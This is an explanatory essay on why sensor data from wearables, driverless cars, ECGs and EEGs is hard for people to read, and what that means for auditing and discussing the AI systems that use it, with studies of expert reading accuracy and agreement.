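# Why sensor data makes AI safety harder to discuss: how well people can read time series and other signals

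## What sensor data is and why inspection matters

Sensor data comes from instruments that measure physical quantities, such as the electrical activity of a heart, the movement of a wrist, or the distance from a car to the kerb. Many AI systems use it, including watches that estimate heart rate, hospital systems that look for disease, and driverless cars and robots that decide how to move. Most sensor data looks to a person like a wavy line or a column of numbers, and few people can interpret a raw heart trace or radar return. This is a problem for AI safety, the field that studies why AI systems behave in unintended ways and how to prevent it, because much of the work consists of people looking at what a system received and what it did in response. It doesn't necessarily make these systems less safe, since people can also judge them by their results, such as how often a driverless car crashes.

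### A watch and a car

A sensor stream is an ongoing sequence of measurements from one or more physical sensors. Computers usually store it as a time series, a list of values in time order. Each measured quantity has its own channel. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second, expressed in hertz (Hz).

Google's Pixel Watch 2 shines green light into the wrist and measures how much comes back, which changes with every pulse of blood. *Pixel Watch* (Roggen, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes ten optical channels, each with its own combination of light source, detector and amplifier setting. Three more channels come from an accelerometer, which senses motion in three dimensions. At 25 Hz, the thirteen channels produce 325 numbers per second. A neural network, a model that learns its calculations from examples, assigns probabilities to 94 narrow bands of heart rate and uses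 them to produce one value per second. The wearer sees only that value, which is a model's estimate even though it feels like a measurement.

To learn this, the network needed labels, which are records of what was happening during each stretch of signal. Here, the labels were heart rates recorded at the same time by a chest strap. They served as the ground truth, a record of what was really happening that was established independently of the model. Roggen and colleagues gathered 9,319 hours of these paired recordings from 962 people, then tested the watch on 229 others during exercise. Its readings differed from the strap's by about two beats per minute on average, and about 95% of the differences fell between ten beats too low and nine too high.

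Wearables track more than heart rate. *LSM-2* (2025), a study of models that learn from wearable data, lists five sensors with very different sampling rates. The table compares these rates with those of the sensors on a research car, a Volkswagen described in *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors* (2026). For the car, each lidar reading is a whole sweep and each camera reading is a whole image.

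| Device | Sensor | What it measures | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable | Optical pulse sensor | Blood flow at the wrist | 100 |
| Wearable | Accelerometer | Movement | 25 |
| Wearable | Skin conductance sensor | How well the skin carries current | 200 |
| Wearable | Thermometer | Skin temperature | 6 |
| Wearable | Altimeter | Air pressure | 10 |
| Car | Lidar | Distance to surfaces all around | 10 |
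| Car | Cameras | Images | 10 |
| Car | Radar | Position and speed of objects | about 18 |
| Car | Vehicle sensors | Wheel speed, steering angle, turning | 50 |

At 200 Hz, one day of skin conductance is about 17 million values. Storing them all for every wearer would be too expensive and drain the battery, so wearable devices summarize each minute as a set of figures called features. *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) uses 26 features for each of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 37,440 values per day. Zhang and colleagues note that one such day, written out as text, would fill more than 200,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models read.

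Some of the features, such as the step count, are easy to understand. Others are harder, such as the kurtosis of the wrist's movement (roughly, how far rare extreme values dominate) and the Shannon entropy of the intervals between heartbeats (how unpredictable they are). The record also has gaps, because people take their watches off to charge them and some sensors switch off during sleep. In eight days of data that *LSM-2* shows as examples, between 27% and 63% of the values are missing. The original waveforms are gone too. A later model, in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), uses 34 signals per minute, but its devices still do not keep the raw readings, so an investigator could not go back to them.

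Labels for a day of ordinary life are scarcer than labels for heart rate. Photographs on the web often come with captions and medical scans with reports, but people don't write descriptions of their own wrist movements. Zhang and colleagues had to rely on what the device recognised and what wearers chose to log, such as a bicycle ride from minute 550 to minute 561 or a mood of "Frustrated" at minute 1,110.

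A driverless car has more kinds of sensor and produces far more data. Waymo (2024), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, gave its sixth-generation system 13 cameras, four lidar units, six radars and a set of external microphones. Lidar sends out laser beams and builds a three-dimensional picture from the reflections, which Waymo (2026) calls a point cloud. Radar measures distance and speed, even in snow and heavy rain. The data streams are not synchronized. In nuScenes, a public driving dataset that *CrossLiDAR* (2026) uses, the cameras run at 12 Hz and the radars at 13 Hz, while the labels cover only two moments per second.

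Those labels are boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects. *STELLAR*, a Waymo study (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), defines each box by seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its size and one for the direction it faces. The training data covers 169,000 hours of driving and contains 431 billion boxes. A person who spent one second on each box, without sleeping, would need more than 13,000 years. People therefore drew boxes for only part of the data, and a second model learned from those and labelled the rest. Unlike a car on the road, that model could use later frames as well as earlier ones. Even so, most of the labels used to train the driving model are another model's output, which makes them a much less reliable ground truth than the chest strap in the watch study.

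### Classifiers, forecasters and controllers

Systems that run on sensor data do broadly three kinds of work. The first is classification, which assigns a stretch of signal to a category. EchoNext, for example, uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate whether a patient has structural heart disease, such as a faulty valve. According to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, EchoNext's developers used over a million ECGs, each labelled from an ultrasound scan of the same heart. Given one patient with the disease and one without, the model ranks the one with the disease higher about 85% of the time. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, a medical review, describes the patterns that such models pick up as "imperceptible to human readers", so a doctor who wants to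 check the model's answer may get little help from looking at the ECG.

Forecasters predict the next values of a series from the past ones. Until recently, an analyst fitted a new model to every dataset. A time series foundation model is a large model that learns from many time series and then forecasts new ones, often without further training. In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) report that these models usually have tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that some extra training on the target data consistently improved accuracy. Even without extra training, the three models compared in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) had lower error on GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting test, than every older statistical or neural method the paper lists.

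A controller turns sensor readings into movement. Fifty times a second, the humanoid robot controller in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026) takes 67 numbers about the robot's body, plus the motion it is supposed to follow, and returns target positions for 29 joints. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a humanoid whose lowest layer sends motor commands 1,000 times a second. No person can read data that fast in any format.

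Car makers disagree about how much of a controller should be open to inspection. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo's network also produces a list of objects and a layout of the road as intermediate steps, and separate software checks each planned path before the car follows it, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches its decisions. Waymo competes with the firms it is criticising, so this claim should be treated with some caution, but its own design shows that a controller can have readable stages between the sensors and the wheels.

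### Readable data and interpretable models

Discussions of AI transparency often confuse whether a person can understand the data with whether a person can understand the model. Researchers usually use "interpretability" to mean understanding the model.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain the second with a model that predicts a salary from age and years of schooling. It multiplies each by a fixed number and adds the results, so anyone can see which of the two counts for more. A deep neural network has millions or billions of such numbers, and they connect to one another instead of corresponding directly to age or schooling. Rudner and Toner point out that "black box" is a slightly inaccurate name, since engineers can look at every number inside. But engineers cannot easily relate those numbers to anything people care about, such as why the network mistook a cat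 for a dog.

In the cat example, the model is opaque but the data is readable, so even a child can look at the photograph and see that the network got it wrong.

If the salary model instead took two features from the wearable, it might produce a risk score equal to 0.8 times the kurtosis of wrist movement plus 0.3 times the entropy of the heartbeat intervals. (The weights are invented.) The model would be as simple as before, and a reader could work out the score on paper, but hardly anyone could tell whether the score was sensible or notice that an input was wrong. A product close to this is already on sale. Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025) describes a watch feature that checks 30 days of optical readings for signs of high blood pressure, without measuring blood pressure. The regulator's summary (in a copy hosted by Innolitics) shows that a linear model, the same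 type as the salary model, makes the final classification. But its inputs come from a deep network trained on unlabelled readings from more than 86,000 people.

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, came to the same distinction through practice. One of their projects gave child-welfare screeners a risk score from a simple regression over more than 400 features and showed how much each feature had contributed. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Zytek and colleagues conclude that models are only as interpretable as their features. They did not run a controlled comparison of good and bad features, but they draw on their own projects in five quite different fields.

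In one of those projects, however, six experienced clinicians who were using a model to predict complications after heart surgery found some of the summary features harder to interpret than the original signals. So readability depends on the reader, and summarizing a signal does not always make it easier to interpret.

### The argument and what would count against it

Rudner and Toner observe that many laws and institutions assume a right to ask for an explanation. For example, a bank customer can ask why their credit limit is so low, and a soldier may have to explain an action to a court-martial. An argument about sensor data builds on the same assumption.

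1. People can oversee, audit, debate or write rules for a system only through material they understand.
2. Raw sensor streams are not such material for most people.
3. The aids that make the streams understandable, such as charts, summary features and descriptions in words, lose or distort information in ways those people cannot check.

If all three premises are true, systems that run on sensor data are harder to keep safe and to discuss than systems that work in text.

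The obvious challenge to premise 1 is that nobody needs to read the inputs if results are enough for regulators and the public. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, and a voter can weigh that figure without having seen a point cloud. Apple's own study found that its blood-pressure alerts miss about 59% of the people they should catch, according to University of Utah Health (2026), and someone who knows nothing about optical pulse signals can use that figure too. But such figures may not always be enough. Waymo had relied on safety statistics to win trust, and began to explain how its system works after several deadly incidents involving pets, according to Jones (2025) in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*.

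*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) gives premise 2 some support. It says that people understand a photograph or a text instinctively, but need expert knowledge or extra tools to understand a signal plotted over time. The paper is a survey, and it makes this observation in its introduction without testing it. Experiments in which ordinary people learned to read such signals quickly and well would count against the premise. The premise is also plainly weaker for some sensors than for others. A camera stream consists of pictures, and a lay reader can make out a cyclist in Waymo's published lidar image, but pulse, vibration and skin conductance signals contain no such recognizable objects. Even where most people cannot read a signal, they might reasonably leave it to experts, as they do with the drawings for a bridge, provided that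 the experts read it accurately.

An aid would count against premise 3 if it kept the information that matters, or if a lay user could catch its mistakes. Some mistakes are easy to catch. The wearer of a watch can count their own pulse for a minute, anyone can compare the boxes a car has drawn with the camera image underneath, and a user can test Apple's alert with a home blood-pressure monitor. But these methods only check the system's answer, and an auditor or a court will often also want an explanation of why the signal led to that answer, which these methods can't check.

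The conclusion also depends on how well people can inspect text. A large language model's internals are at least as opaque as those of a heart-trace classifier, so any advantage it has must come from people being able to read its inputs and outputs. Safety and ease of discussion are also separate parts of the conclusion, since a car might have an excellent safety record even if hardly anyone outside the company can argue about it in detail.

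## Why raw signals are hard for people to read

Raw signals such as accelerometer traces are hard to read, partly because they can contain events that last a fraction of a second, and partly because people have never agreed on names for most of the shapes in them.

### Shapes without agreed names

Someone can describe a photograph as "a dog on a sofa", and the listener will know what to look for. There are few such words for signals. People talk about spikes and dips, but *ShapeTalk* (2026), which presents a tool for searching time series in ordinary language, points out that the same word can mean different patterns at different time scales. A "sudden drop" in heart rate might take five seconds on one chart and three weeks on another. The tool searches only windows of a fixed length so that users know which time scale their words refer to.

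Researchers have also designed formal languages for describing shapes. Tan (2026), in *TT-SAX*, finds that searching very large collections and writing the descriptions are obstacles throughout this work. One early language, SDL, requires the user to write each shape as a formal expression. Later tools accept ordinary words, but some can only search data that fits in a computer's memory. According to Tan, no earlier approach overcomes more than one of these obstacles. Tan is presenting a competing system, so this judgment may be a little harsh.

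### One reading, several causes

An accelerometer responds to both gravity and movement, and a single reading does not separate them. A phone lying level on a table reads 9.81 m/s² along the axis that points up through its screen and zero along the other two. If someone tilts one end up by 10° and holds the phone still, part of gravity acts along its length, and that axis reads 9.81 × sin 10° ≈ 1.70 m/s². A level phone can give the same value on that axis in a car that speeds up at 1.70 m/s², enough to reach 50 km/h from rest in about eight seconds.

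The axis through the screen reads slightly less on the tilted phone, 9.81 × cos 10° ≈ 9.66 m/s² compared with 9.81 on the accelerating one, but a bumpy road shakes the reading by much more than this difference of about 0.15. Even with a perfect accelerometer, an engineer could not be sure the phone was tilted, because a level phone that accelerates forwards at 1.70 and downwards at 0.15 produces the same three numbers as the motionless, tilted phone. The engineer would need a second sensor, such as a gyroscope, which measures rotation and would have registered the tilt as it happened.

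Different everyday movements can also produce similar signals. Burchard, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Dataset for detecting Handwashing in daily Life*, recorded the wrist movements of 22 people with compulsive handwashing over 28 days. The watch prompted wearers to confirm each wash its model detected, and they mostly answered no. The model had mistaken brushing teeth, kneading dough, riding a motorcycle and showing a ticket on public transport for handwashing. Part of the problem was that it had been trained on laboratory recordings of other people. But the models that Burchard and colleagues trained on the new recordings also performed poorly, with an average F1 score of 0.33 on people who were not in the training data. The F1 score penalises both missed washes and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and the chance level was 0.03.

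Some differences that matter to people may hardly appear in the signal. The wearers marked every wash as compulsive or routine. Burchard and colleagues tested the six participants whose labels seemed most reliable and found no significant difference in average strength of movement between the two kinds of wash for any of them. One participant's compulsive washes looked more vigorous on a plot, but this was not typical.

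### Rhythms and relations between channels

A plot over time shows the level of a signal at each moment, so it shows frequency poorly. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, trained a model to tell whether a man or a woman was saying the word "nine", and it classified every test recording correctly. Yet a plot of the sound wave has no structure that a person can interpret. The useful difference is in pitch, since women's voices typically vibrate 165 to 255 times a second and men's 90 to 155. A viewer would have to count the cycles to see this on the plot. The difference becomes clear only after a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into the frequencies it contains.

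Sampling can create a rhythm that isn't in the original signal. Suppose a machine vibrates at 60 Hz and a sensor takes 50 readings a second. The machine completes 60/50 = 1.2 vibrations between readings. A full vibration returns the machine to where it started, so the readings show only the remaining 0.2. One apparent cycle therefore takes five readings, and the plot shows a clean wave at 50/5 = 10 Hz.

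Engineers call this aliasing, and it affects every frequency above half the sampling rate, in this case 25 Hz. Vibrations at 40 Hz and 90 Hz would also appear as 10 Hz. The usual remedy is to filter out the high frequencies before sampling, or to sample faster (here, more than 120 times a second). Once the sensor has stored the readings, even the best expert could not tell from them alone which vibration had produced them.

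Other patterns appear only when channels are compared. Each channel of an ECG, called a lead, corresponds to a different measurement location. Peter and colleagues give the example of right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction that produces characteristic shapes in two leads, V1 and V6, so a doctor has to compare leads. In some signals, the related changes do not even happen at the same time. Putting all the channels on one chart becomes less helpful as their number grows. *Time Series Information Visualization* (2025) compares a chart of three unemployment series with a chart of ten, in which the individual lines are much harder to follow. The Pixel Watch 2 has more channels than that, with thirteen.

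### Device, placement and processing

Someone who has learned to read one device's signals may misread another's. *Enhancing rehabilitation in stroke survivors* describes algorithms that assess arm movement from any three-axis wrist accelerometer, provided that it takes 30 readings a second and its axis directions, plus and minus signs and data format match those of one particular product. Wearing a watch the other way round reverses two of its three axes, so the same gesture produces a different trace. Burchard and colleagues did not record which wrist their participants used, and suspect that this made their first model's mistakes worse.

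Processing changes the signal again. Before training some of their models, Burchard and colleagues applied a filter that keeps movements repeating between about 1 and 18 times a second. This reduces noise, but it also removes the steady pull of gravity, and with it most of the evidence of how the wrist was tilted. In *A Matter of Annotation*, Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven (2023) turned 12.5 readings a second into 25 by inserting extra values between the real ones, so half of the numbers they trained their model on were not sensor measurements. Both steps are common, but someone who opened only the processed file could easily mistake it for what the sensor had recorded.

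### Time scale and the way a plot is drawn

Hand washes make up about 31 of the 2,600 hours that Burchard and colleagues collected, and the average wash in their supervised session lasted 38 seconds. If an eight-hour day is plotted on a screen 1,500 pixels wide, each column of pixels covers 19 seconds and 960 readings, so an average wash is two pixels wide. If the screen shows one minute at a time, a wash is big enough to examine, but the whole dataset fills 156,000 screens. Slow changes cause the opposite problem, because a person watching a live pulse signal would not notice a drift that took a month.

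The proportions of a plot also affect which patterns people can see. *Multi-Scale Banking to 45º* (Heer and Agrawala, 2006) shows the same carbon dioxide measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory in two charts. In the first, which is slightly wider than it is tall, the line visibly curves upwards, showing that the increase is accelerating. In the second, which is almost eight times as wide as it is tall, that curve is hard to see, but the slow rise and quicker fall within each year become clear.

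People compare slopes most accurately when the lines are at around 45°. If a dataset has steep yearly swings and a long-term trend, widening the chart brings the swings closer to 45° but makes the trend almost horizontal, so no single chart shape suits both. Heer and Agrawala's software finds the main rhythms in a dataset and draws a separate chart for each. That solves much of the problem for an analyst who looks at all the charts, but not for someone who receives only one.

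The range of the vertical axis can hide or exaggerate a change. In *Truncating the Y-Axis*, Correll, Bertini and Franconeri reproduce a published chart of global temperature since 1880 whose axis runs from -10 to 110 degrees Fahrenheit, which makes the warming look like a flat line. On an axis from 55 to 60 degrees, the same figures clearly rise. In their online experiments, a shortened axis made differences look more severe, even when the design showed that part of the axis was missing. Correll and colleagues conclude that designers should choose the range based on how large a change must be to matter. Most people know how large that is for temperature or money but not for skin conductance, so they cannot tell whether a skin conductance chart exaggerates a change.

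People can misjudge the average of a signal even when the line chart is well drawn. In *Average Estimates in Line Graphs Are Biased Toward Areas of Higher Variability*, Moritz, Padilla and colleagues (2023) asked people to drag a horizontal line to the average value of a graph, in two experiments, one with about 140 participants and one with 420. People placed the line too high when the upper part of the graph was more jagged, and too low when the lower part was. This is likely because a jagged stretch uses more ink than a smooth one of the same duration, and so attracts more attention. Plotting the data as separate dots instead of a line reduced the error. A nurse who used a line chart to judge whether a patient's average heart rate had been above a limit could make the same mistake.

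People also reproduce some features of a signal more accurately than others. In *Visual Stenography* (Proma, Correll and colleagues, 2025), 20 engineering students redrew nine noisy line charts, including one channel of an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The students generally reproduced trends and large peaks well, but they were less accurate with repeating cycles. Their sketches of daily temperatures went up and down, but most had the wrong number of cycles. As the noise increased, more of them drew only the overall trend.

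This experiment may overstate people's ability in some ways and understate it in others. All the students had done research on visualization, and the chart stayed in view while they drew, so ordinary viewers would probably have done worse. But Proma and colleagues had told the students that an exact copy was unnecessary, so drawing the wrong number of cycles does not prove that they could not count them. The result is still a warning for signals such as machine vibration, where the exact rhythm may identify a fault.

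### Why annotators need video

People who label movement data have a strong reason to learn to read it, but they usually work from something else. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Virtual Annotators for Time-series Physical Sensing Data* (Hota, Chatterjee and Chakraborty, 2024) says the raw numbers are often too obscure "even for an expert", so annotators rely on video or audio of the same moments. The paper assumes this without testing it, since its experiments were on a language model, not human experts. But the way other researchers collect labels supports the assumption.

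For *Hang-Time HAR* (2023), a set of wrist recordings, basketball players stood still, jumped and stood still again. The researchers shifted the accelerometer trace until the jump lined up with the video, then labelled the activities. In *Validation and comparative study of the Motus system*, which tested a movement classifier, participants held the camera and dropped onto their heels three times, producing spikes in the signal and shakes in the picture. Both methods rely on a large, isolated spike, one of the few shapes that almost anyone can find in a motion trace.

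Labeling sensor data from video also leaves gaps. *Every Step Counts*, a study of step counting in people with neurological conditions, left out any data where the feet were out of view for more than a second, such as during visits to the toilet. A film crew is impractical for longer recordings. The 151 people in *CAPTURE-24* (2024) wore a wrist sensor for about a day and a camera while they were awake, and annotators labeled the data using the time-stamped images and sleep diaries. Hota and colleagues add that jogging and running can look alike on video even when the acceleration clearly differs. The label is then less accurate than the signal, because the annotator misses a difference that the sensor recorded.

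People can still make some sense of a raw trace if they already know roughly what happened. Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven asked 11 people to label their own daily activities. From memory, they tended to round times to the nearest five or ten minutes. In the second week they could also see a plot of their movements, and their labels agreed better with the times they had recorded with a button or an app during each activity. Six of the 11 were signal-processing researchers, so the result may overstate how well most people would do.

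Burchard and colleagues tried something similar with outside annotators. The wearers had pressed a button after washing, and two annotators searched the nearby signal for the start and end of each wash. They had to rate their certainty, because the start and end were not always visible. Models scored slightly better with these labels than with automatic ones based on a typical duration, so the annotators did extract information from the trace. But they knew that a wash had taken place and about when, which made their task far easier than working out from the trace alone what somebody had been doing.

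### Photographs, sound, lidar and heart traces

None of these difficulties applies to all sensor data. A digital photograph starts as millions of light readings, which would be unreadable as a list of numbers. People need no specialist training to understand those readings as a grid of colours, because they have been recognising objects by sight all their lives. Similarly, nobody can read the recording of "nine" as a plot, but when a loudspeaker plays the same numbers, any English speaker will recognise the word, and most will guess correctly whether the speaker is a man or a woman.

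People can't sense distance with lasers, but they can read a lidar point cloud as a picture because its readings are positions in space. Distant objects that return only a few points are harder to recognize.

These conversions work because the data suits a human sense. They are much less useful for skin conductance. A designer could turn it into a tone or a colour, but people would first have to learn which tones or colours indicate calm and which indicate fear.

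The ECG shows that people can learn to read such signals. It looks no more like an everyday object than a vibration trace does, and a patient sees only a row of spikes. But cardiologists have clear definitions for many of its shapes and, according to Peter and colleagues, can interpret them reliably, although even specialists make mistakes.

People can read data when it suits human perception or when they have had enough training, and whether it came from a sensor matters much less. Even text takes years to learn to read. Most people can usually understand what cameras and microphones record, so the premise that they cannot understand raw sensor streams is too broad. Other signals can also become readable if people develop training for them or find better ways to display them.

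### Sensors designed for people and for machines

Designers often process sensor data to suit human eyes, which may remove information that an AI system could use. Hart, in *How AIs See Our World*, describes a 2025 study of photographs taken in low light. Ordinary software brightens such photographs and removes the noise, but the researchers kept the noise because pixels that look meaningless to a person can still help a model recognise patterns. The images had ugly purple marks, but a model worked out people's poses from them significantly better than from images brightened for human viewers.

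The standard ECG is also simplified for human readers. The machine calculates twelve leads from ten electrodes and filters the signal so that doctors can read the trace more easily. A model trained on these recordings therefore learns from simplified data, although it could in principle use a hundred leads or unfiltered voltages. Some studies have found that 80-lead ECGs detect heart attacks better than twelve-lead ones, which suggests that the standard format leaves out something useful. These studies do not show how much a modern AI system would gain from the extra leads.

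Doctors have no definitions for the shapes in a hundred-lead recording. If the model's output indicated a heart attack, they could not check the recording for the usual signs, and they might not notice that an electrode had come loose. Supporters of machine-oriented sensors can reply that the twelve-lead ECG was once just as unfamiliar, and that doctors learned to read it by collecting cases over many years. They can also point to lidar, which no human driver uses but whose data people can view as a scene.

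A designer can often provide one version of a signal for the model and another for people. A camera that stores its original readings can produce an image for each, and a hundred-lead device could print a standard ECG alongside its full recording. Wearables that discard their raw waveforms can't do this. Even when there is a version for people, it may omit information the model used. If the model bases its diagnosis on a pattern that appears only in the additional leads, the standard printout may look normal, and a doctor who relied on it might wrongly overrule the model or have no way to tell that the model was mistaken.

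## How accurately experts read signals

Medicine is where people are most likely to read signals well, because doctors have trained for decades to read ECGs and EEGs. Even so, cardiologists get about a quarter of ECG test answers wrong, and EEG specialists often disagree about whether a recording contains a seizure.

### Accuracy on ECG tests

In 2020, Cook, Oh and Pusic combined 78 studies that tested doctors or medical students on reading ECGs, with more than 10,000 participants in all. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research for doctors, gives the pooled accuracy as 42% for medical students, 56% for residents (doctors in specialist training), 69% for practising physicians and 75% for cardiologists and trainee cardiologists. Training raised scores, but the median afterwards was still only 67%.

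These figures do not show how often cardiologists make mistakes at work. In *Assessments of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skill* (2022), the same three researchers examined the tests used in 85 studies and found they were often poor. The median test had only ten ECGs. On such a test, a cardiologist who reads 75% of all ECGs correctly would, by luck, score 60% or less about one time in five and 90% or more about one time in four. This luck matters a lot when judging one doctor, but much less in an average over thousands of people.

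A bigger problem for the average is that few studies reported how the testers chose the ECGs. A test could understate how accurately cardiologists read ordinary patients' ECGs if it was full of rare disorders, or overstate it if it used textbook examples. The choice may matter less than expected, since scores differed little between simple and complex ECGs, according to NEJM Clinician.

The answer keys were also uncertain. Two or more experts set them in 32 of the 85 studies, and a single expert set them in five. Only five studies used clinical data about the patients. In many of these tests, a reading therefore counted as correct if it matched what other people had seen in the same trace.

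Measured accuracy also depends on how strictly the examiner marks. In *pECGreview*, a study of an online training program for reading children's ECGs, 192 trainees and specialists got 66% of their readings right, made minor errors in about 22% and major errors in about 12%. The researchers gave half marks for minor errors, so the average score was 77%. If only major errors had counted, the same readings would have scored 88%.

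Studies closer to practice also find many disagreements. In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, senior emergency doctors read 905 ECGs during their normal work, and cardiologists then read the same ECGs. The two groups gave similar interpretations of 78% of the ECGs, but agreed on only 66% when identifying major abnormalities. The emergency doctors did better on the most practical question, how urgent the case was, which they judged correctly 82% of the time.

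Experience seems to improve accuracy only slowly. *Physician accuracy in interpreting potential ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction electrocardiograms* tested doctors on ECGs that suggested a type of heart attack needing urgent treatment. They recognized 65% of the real heart attacks and correctly ruled out 79% of the other cases. The odds of a correct reading rose by about 6% with every five years of experience, and cardiologists were not significantly better than emergency doctors with the same experience. These ECGs were difficult, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately doctors read routine ones.

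Doctors at work usually know things that the ECG doesn't show, such as the patient's age and whether they have chest pain. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites studies in which a patient's history changed how accurately doctors read the ECG. Tests that leave out the history may therefore underestimate doctors' accuracy. But an auditor who has only a model's input and output is in much the same position as a doctor without the history.

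### Measuring agreement between EEG readers

For many EEG patterns, no separate test can settle who is right, so researchers measure how often readers agree with each other. Simple percentages can mislead, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two readers examine the same 100 recordings and each reports a seizure in ten, but only five recordings are on both lists. They agree on 90 recordings, five with a reported seizure and 85 without. If each had picked ten recordings at random, we would expect both to report a seizure in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of recordings and both to report none in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82)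 ≈ 0.44. The table compares this with a case in which each reader reports a seizure in half of the recordings.

| | Rare seizures | Common seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers report a seizure | 5 | 45 |
| Only one reader reports a seizure | 10 | 10 |
| Neither reports a seizure | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The readers disagree about ten recordings in both cases. But when seizures are rare, those ten are a large share of the recordings in which anyone saw a seizure, and kappa is much lower.

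This helps explain some apparently contradictory results. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2023 study by Jing and colleagues in which pairs of experts had a kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.34 for seizures. Yet *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021) describes agreement on seizures as "almost perfect". Technologists and specialist doctors at a hospital in Frankfurt independently read 1,528 recordings and agreed on 97% of them, with a chance-corrected score of 0.97.

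That score was Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from Cohen's kappa. Both readers reported a seizure in 13 recordings, only one did in 44, and neither did in 1,471. From these counts, Cohen's formula puts chance agreement at about 96% and gives a kappa of about 0.36, almost the same as in the 2023 study. Gwet's formula puts chance agreement at about 4%.

Beuchat and colleagues had a good reason to use AC1, since kappa can be low even when readers agree on nearly every recording. But a high AC1 can come almost entirely from recordings in which neither reader reported a seizure. Of the 57 recordings in which at least one reader reported a seizure, both did in only 13. The technologists missed 20 of the 33 recordings in which the specialists reported seizures, and the specialists rejected 24 of the technologists' 37 reports.

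### Patterns and training

Experts also agree more on some patterns because those patterns are easier to recognize. In *Automated Long-Term EEG Review* (Koren, Herta and colleagues, 2018), four certified EEG readers used software that marked suspicious stretches, and spent an average of about three minutes on each six-hour recording. Their agreement (AC1) was 0.86 for burst suppression, in which bursts of brain activity alternate with near silence, but only 0.57 for clear seizure patterns. Two other experts had read the same recordings without a time limit to establish the right answers, but they still disagreed on about 30% of the recordings and needed a third expert to decide.

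Many seizure patterns are hard to classify because no sharp boundary separates seizures from other abnormal rhythms. Alsherbini and colleagues note that these ambiguous patterns are common in intensive care patients, and that experts can have different thresholds for calling a pattern a seizure even after careful training. Standard terminology and training improve agreement but do not remove these differences.

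Experts can agree very closely on a narrow task. In *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery*, two specialists classified 64 recordings from 16 patients who had all had the same kind of brain surgery, and their kappas ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. This shows that people can read some EEG features consistently, but it is weak evidence about how two specialists who don't know each other would read recordings from a mixed group of emergency patients.

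Very low agreement scores also call for caution. In *Interictal and seizure‐onset scalp electroencephalographic patterns in malformations of cortical development*, the readers' agreement on how many seizures they saw was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on several rare patterns was about zero, probably because the 34 recordings contained too few examples to measure it properly.

### What counts as correct for a model

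Status epilepticus is a seizure that lasts too long, or seizures that recur so often that they fill much of an hour. Sometimes it is visible only on an EEG. Missing it can lead to brain damage, and diagnosing it wrongly can lead to harmful treatment. Alsherbini and colleagues tested Clarity, an AI system that detects status epilepticus using a headband with ten electrodes. Ceribell makes both the headband and Clarity, and employs some of the researchers.

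Five to seven experts read each of 604 recordings, without any information about the patient. They differed widely in how they applied the criteria, which were at least ten minutes of continuous seizure activity or seizures for at least 20% of any hour. Eight recordings met the criteria according to a majority of their readers. One expert flagged only one recording, which was among those eight. Another flagged all eight but, judging by the reported error rates, also flagged about 83 others.

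People often settle such disagreements by asking three experts and accepting what at least two of them say. Five of the experts had read every recording, so there were ten possible panels of three. The number of cases ranged from four to 18, depending on the panel.

Clarity's measured accuracy therefore depends on which experts provided the answers. It flagged 43 recordings. If a panel found only four cases, at most 9% of those alerts could be correct, but if the panel found 18, up to 42% could be. Clarity caught seven of the eight cases that a majority of the whole group identified. When panels of three provided the answers, it typically caught 71% of the cases, while experts outside the panel caught 50%. It also raised more false alarms than most of the experts.

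Alsherbini and colleagues argue that most of these false alarms were still useful. Of the 36 recordings that Clarity flagged and the majority did not, three contained shorter seizures, 17 had other patterns closely linked to seizures and 13 had significantly slowed brain activity. A doctor might well want to see those recordings. But calling these alarms useful changes the question from whether the patient has status epilepticus to whether the EEG is abnormal. A system could answer the second question well and still prompt the wrong treatment.

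Testing a model only on recordings that experts agree about would leave out the difficult ones, where a hospital most needs help. At least 80% of the experts agreed on 582 of the 604 recordings, but only two of those were cases of status epilepticus. Clarity detected both, though two cases are far too few to show that it is reliable.

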